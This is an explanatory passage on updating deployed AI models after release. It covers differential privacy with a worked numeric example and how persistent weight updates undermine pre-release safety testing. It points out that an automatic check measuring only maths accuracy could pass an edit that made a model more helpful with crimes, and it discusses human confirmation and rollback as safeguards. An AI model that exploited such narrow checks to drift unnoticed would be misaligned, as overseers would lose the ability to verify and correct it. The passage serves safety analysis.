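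Private data raises a related difficulty. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that privacy law may require a company to delete data while allowing it to keep a model derived from them. Such a company can't retrain from scratch on everything it once had, so it has to update the old model. A proposed safeguard is differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that no single record has much influence. In its simplest form, it guarantees for any outcome that

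p(outcome | data with the record) ≤ e^ε · p(outcome | data without it)

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11. If an assistant would have answered "finance desk" 14% of the time without Tuesday's memo, training on the memo could raise this to at most 15.5%. The guarantee would therefore keep the memo private by preventing the assistant from learning it. Differential privacy suits patterns that appear in many people's records. For a rule that appears in one memo, it is more practical to keep the firm's updates separate and let nobody else use them.

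Updating also undermines safety testing. Developers test one set of weights before release, and the results apply to a changed model only if the change did not affect the tested behaviour. Test-time training is easier to test because the model starts each text with the same weights. Testers can treat those weights and the update rule as one system and try it on many texts, much as they test an ordinary model with many prompts. When updates persist, each customer's model drifts away from the tested one and from other customers' models.

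Subtle damage is harder to notice than a serious failure, like that of the nine-billion-weight model that could no longer answer anything. For example, O'Neill's training on bare statements also weakened a model's use of its prompt, and testing only whether the model had learned the statements would not reveal this. The automatic check in Fan and colleagues' experiment measured accuracy on mathematics problems, so an edit that also made the model more willing to help with a crime could have passed.

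Fan and colleagues propose testing each new version for safety as well as task performance, having a person confirm it before use, and keeping a record so that someone can reverse it. This would work for an edit that takes a few hours to produce and fits in a short program. It is harder to apply to the sleep system, which updates on a fixed schedule. A person could hardly confirm 128 updates while it reads one book. Reversing an update is simple only while it is the most recent one. If the assistant learned a false rule on Tuesday and has updated twenty times since, those later updates depended on weights that already contained the rule. The safe course is to go back to Monday's copy and repeat the twenty updates without the false rule, which is possible only if the firm kept the data behind them.
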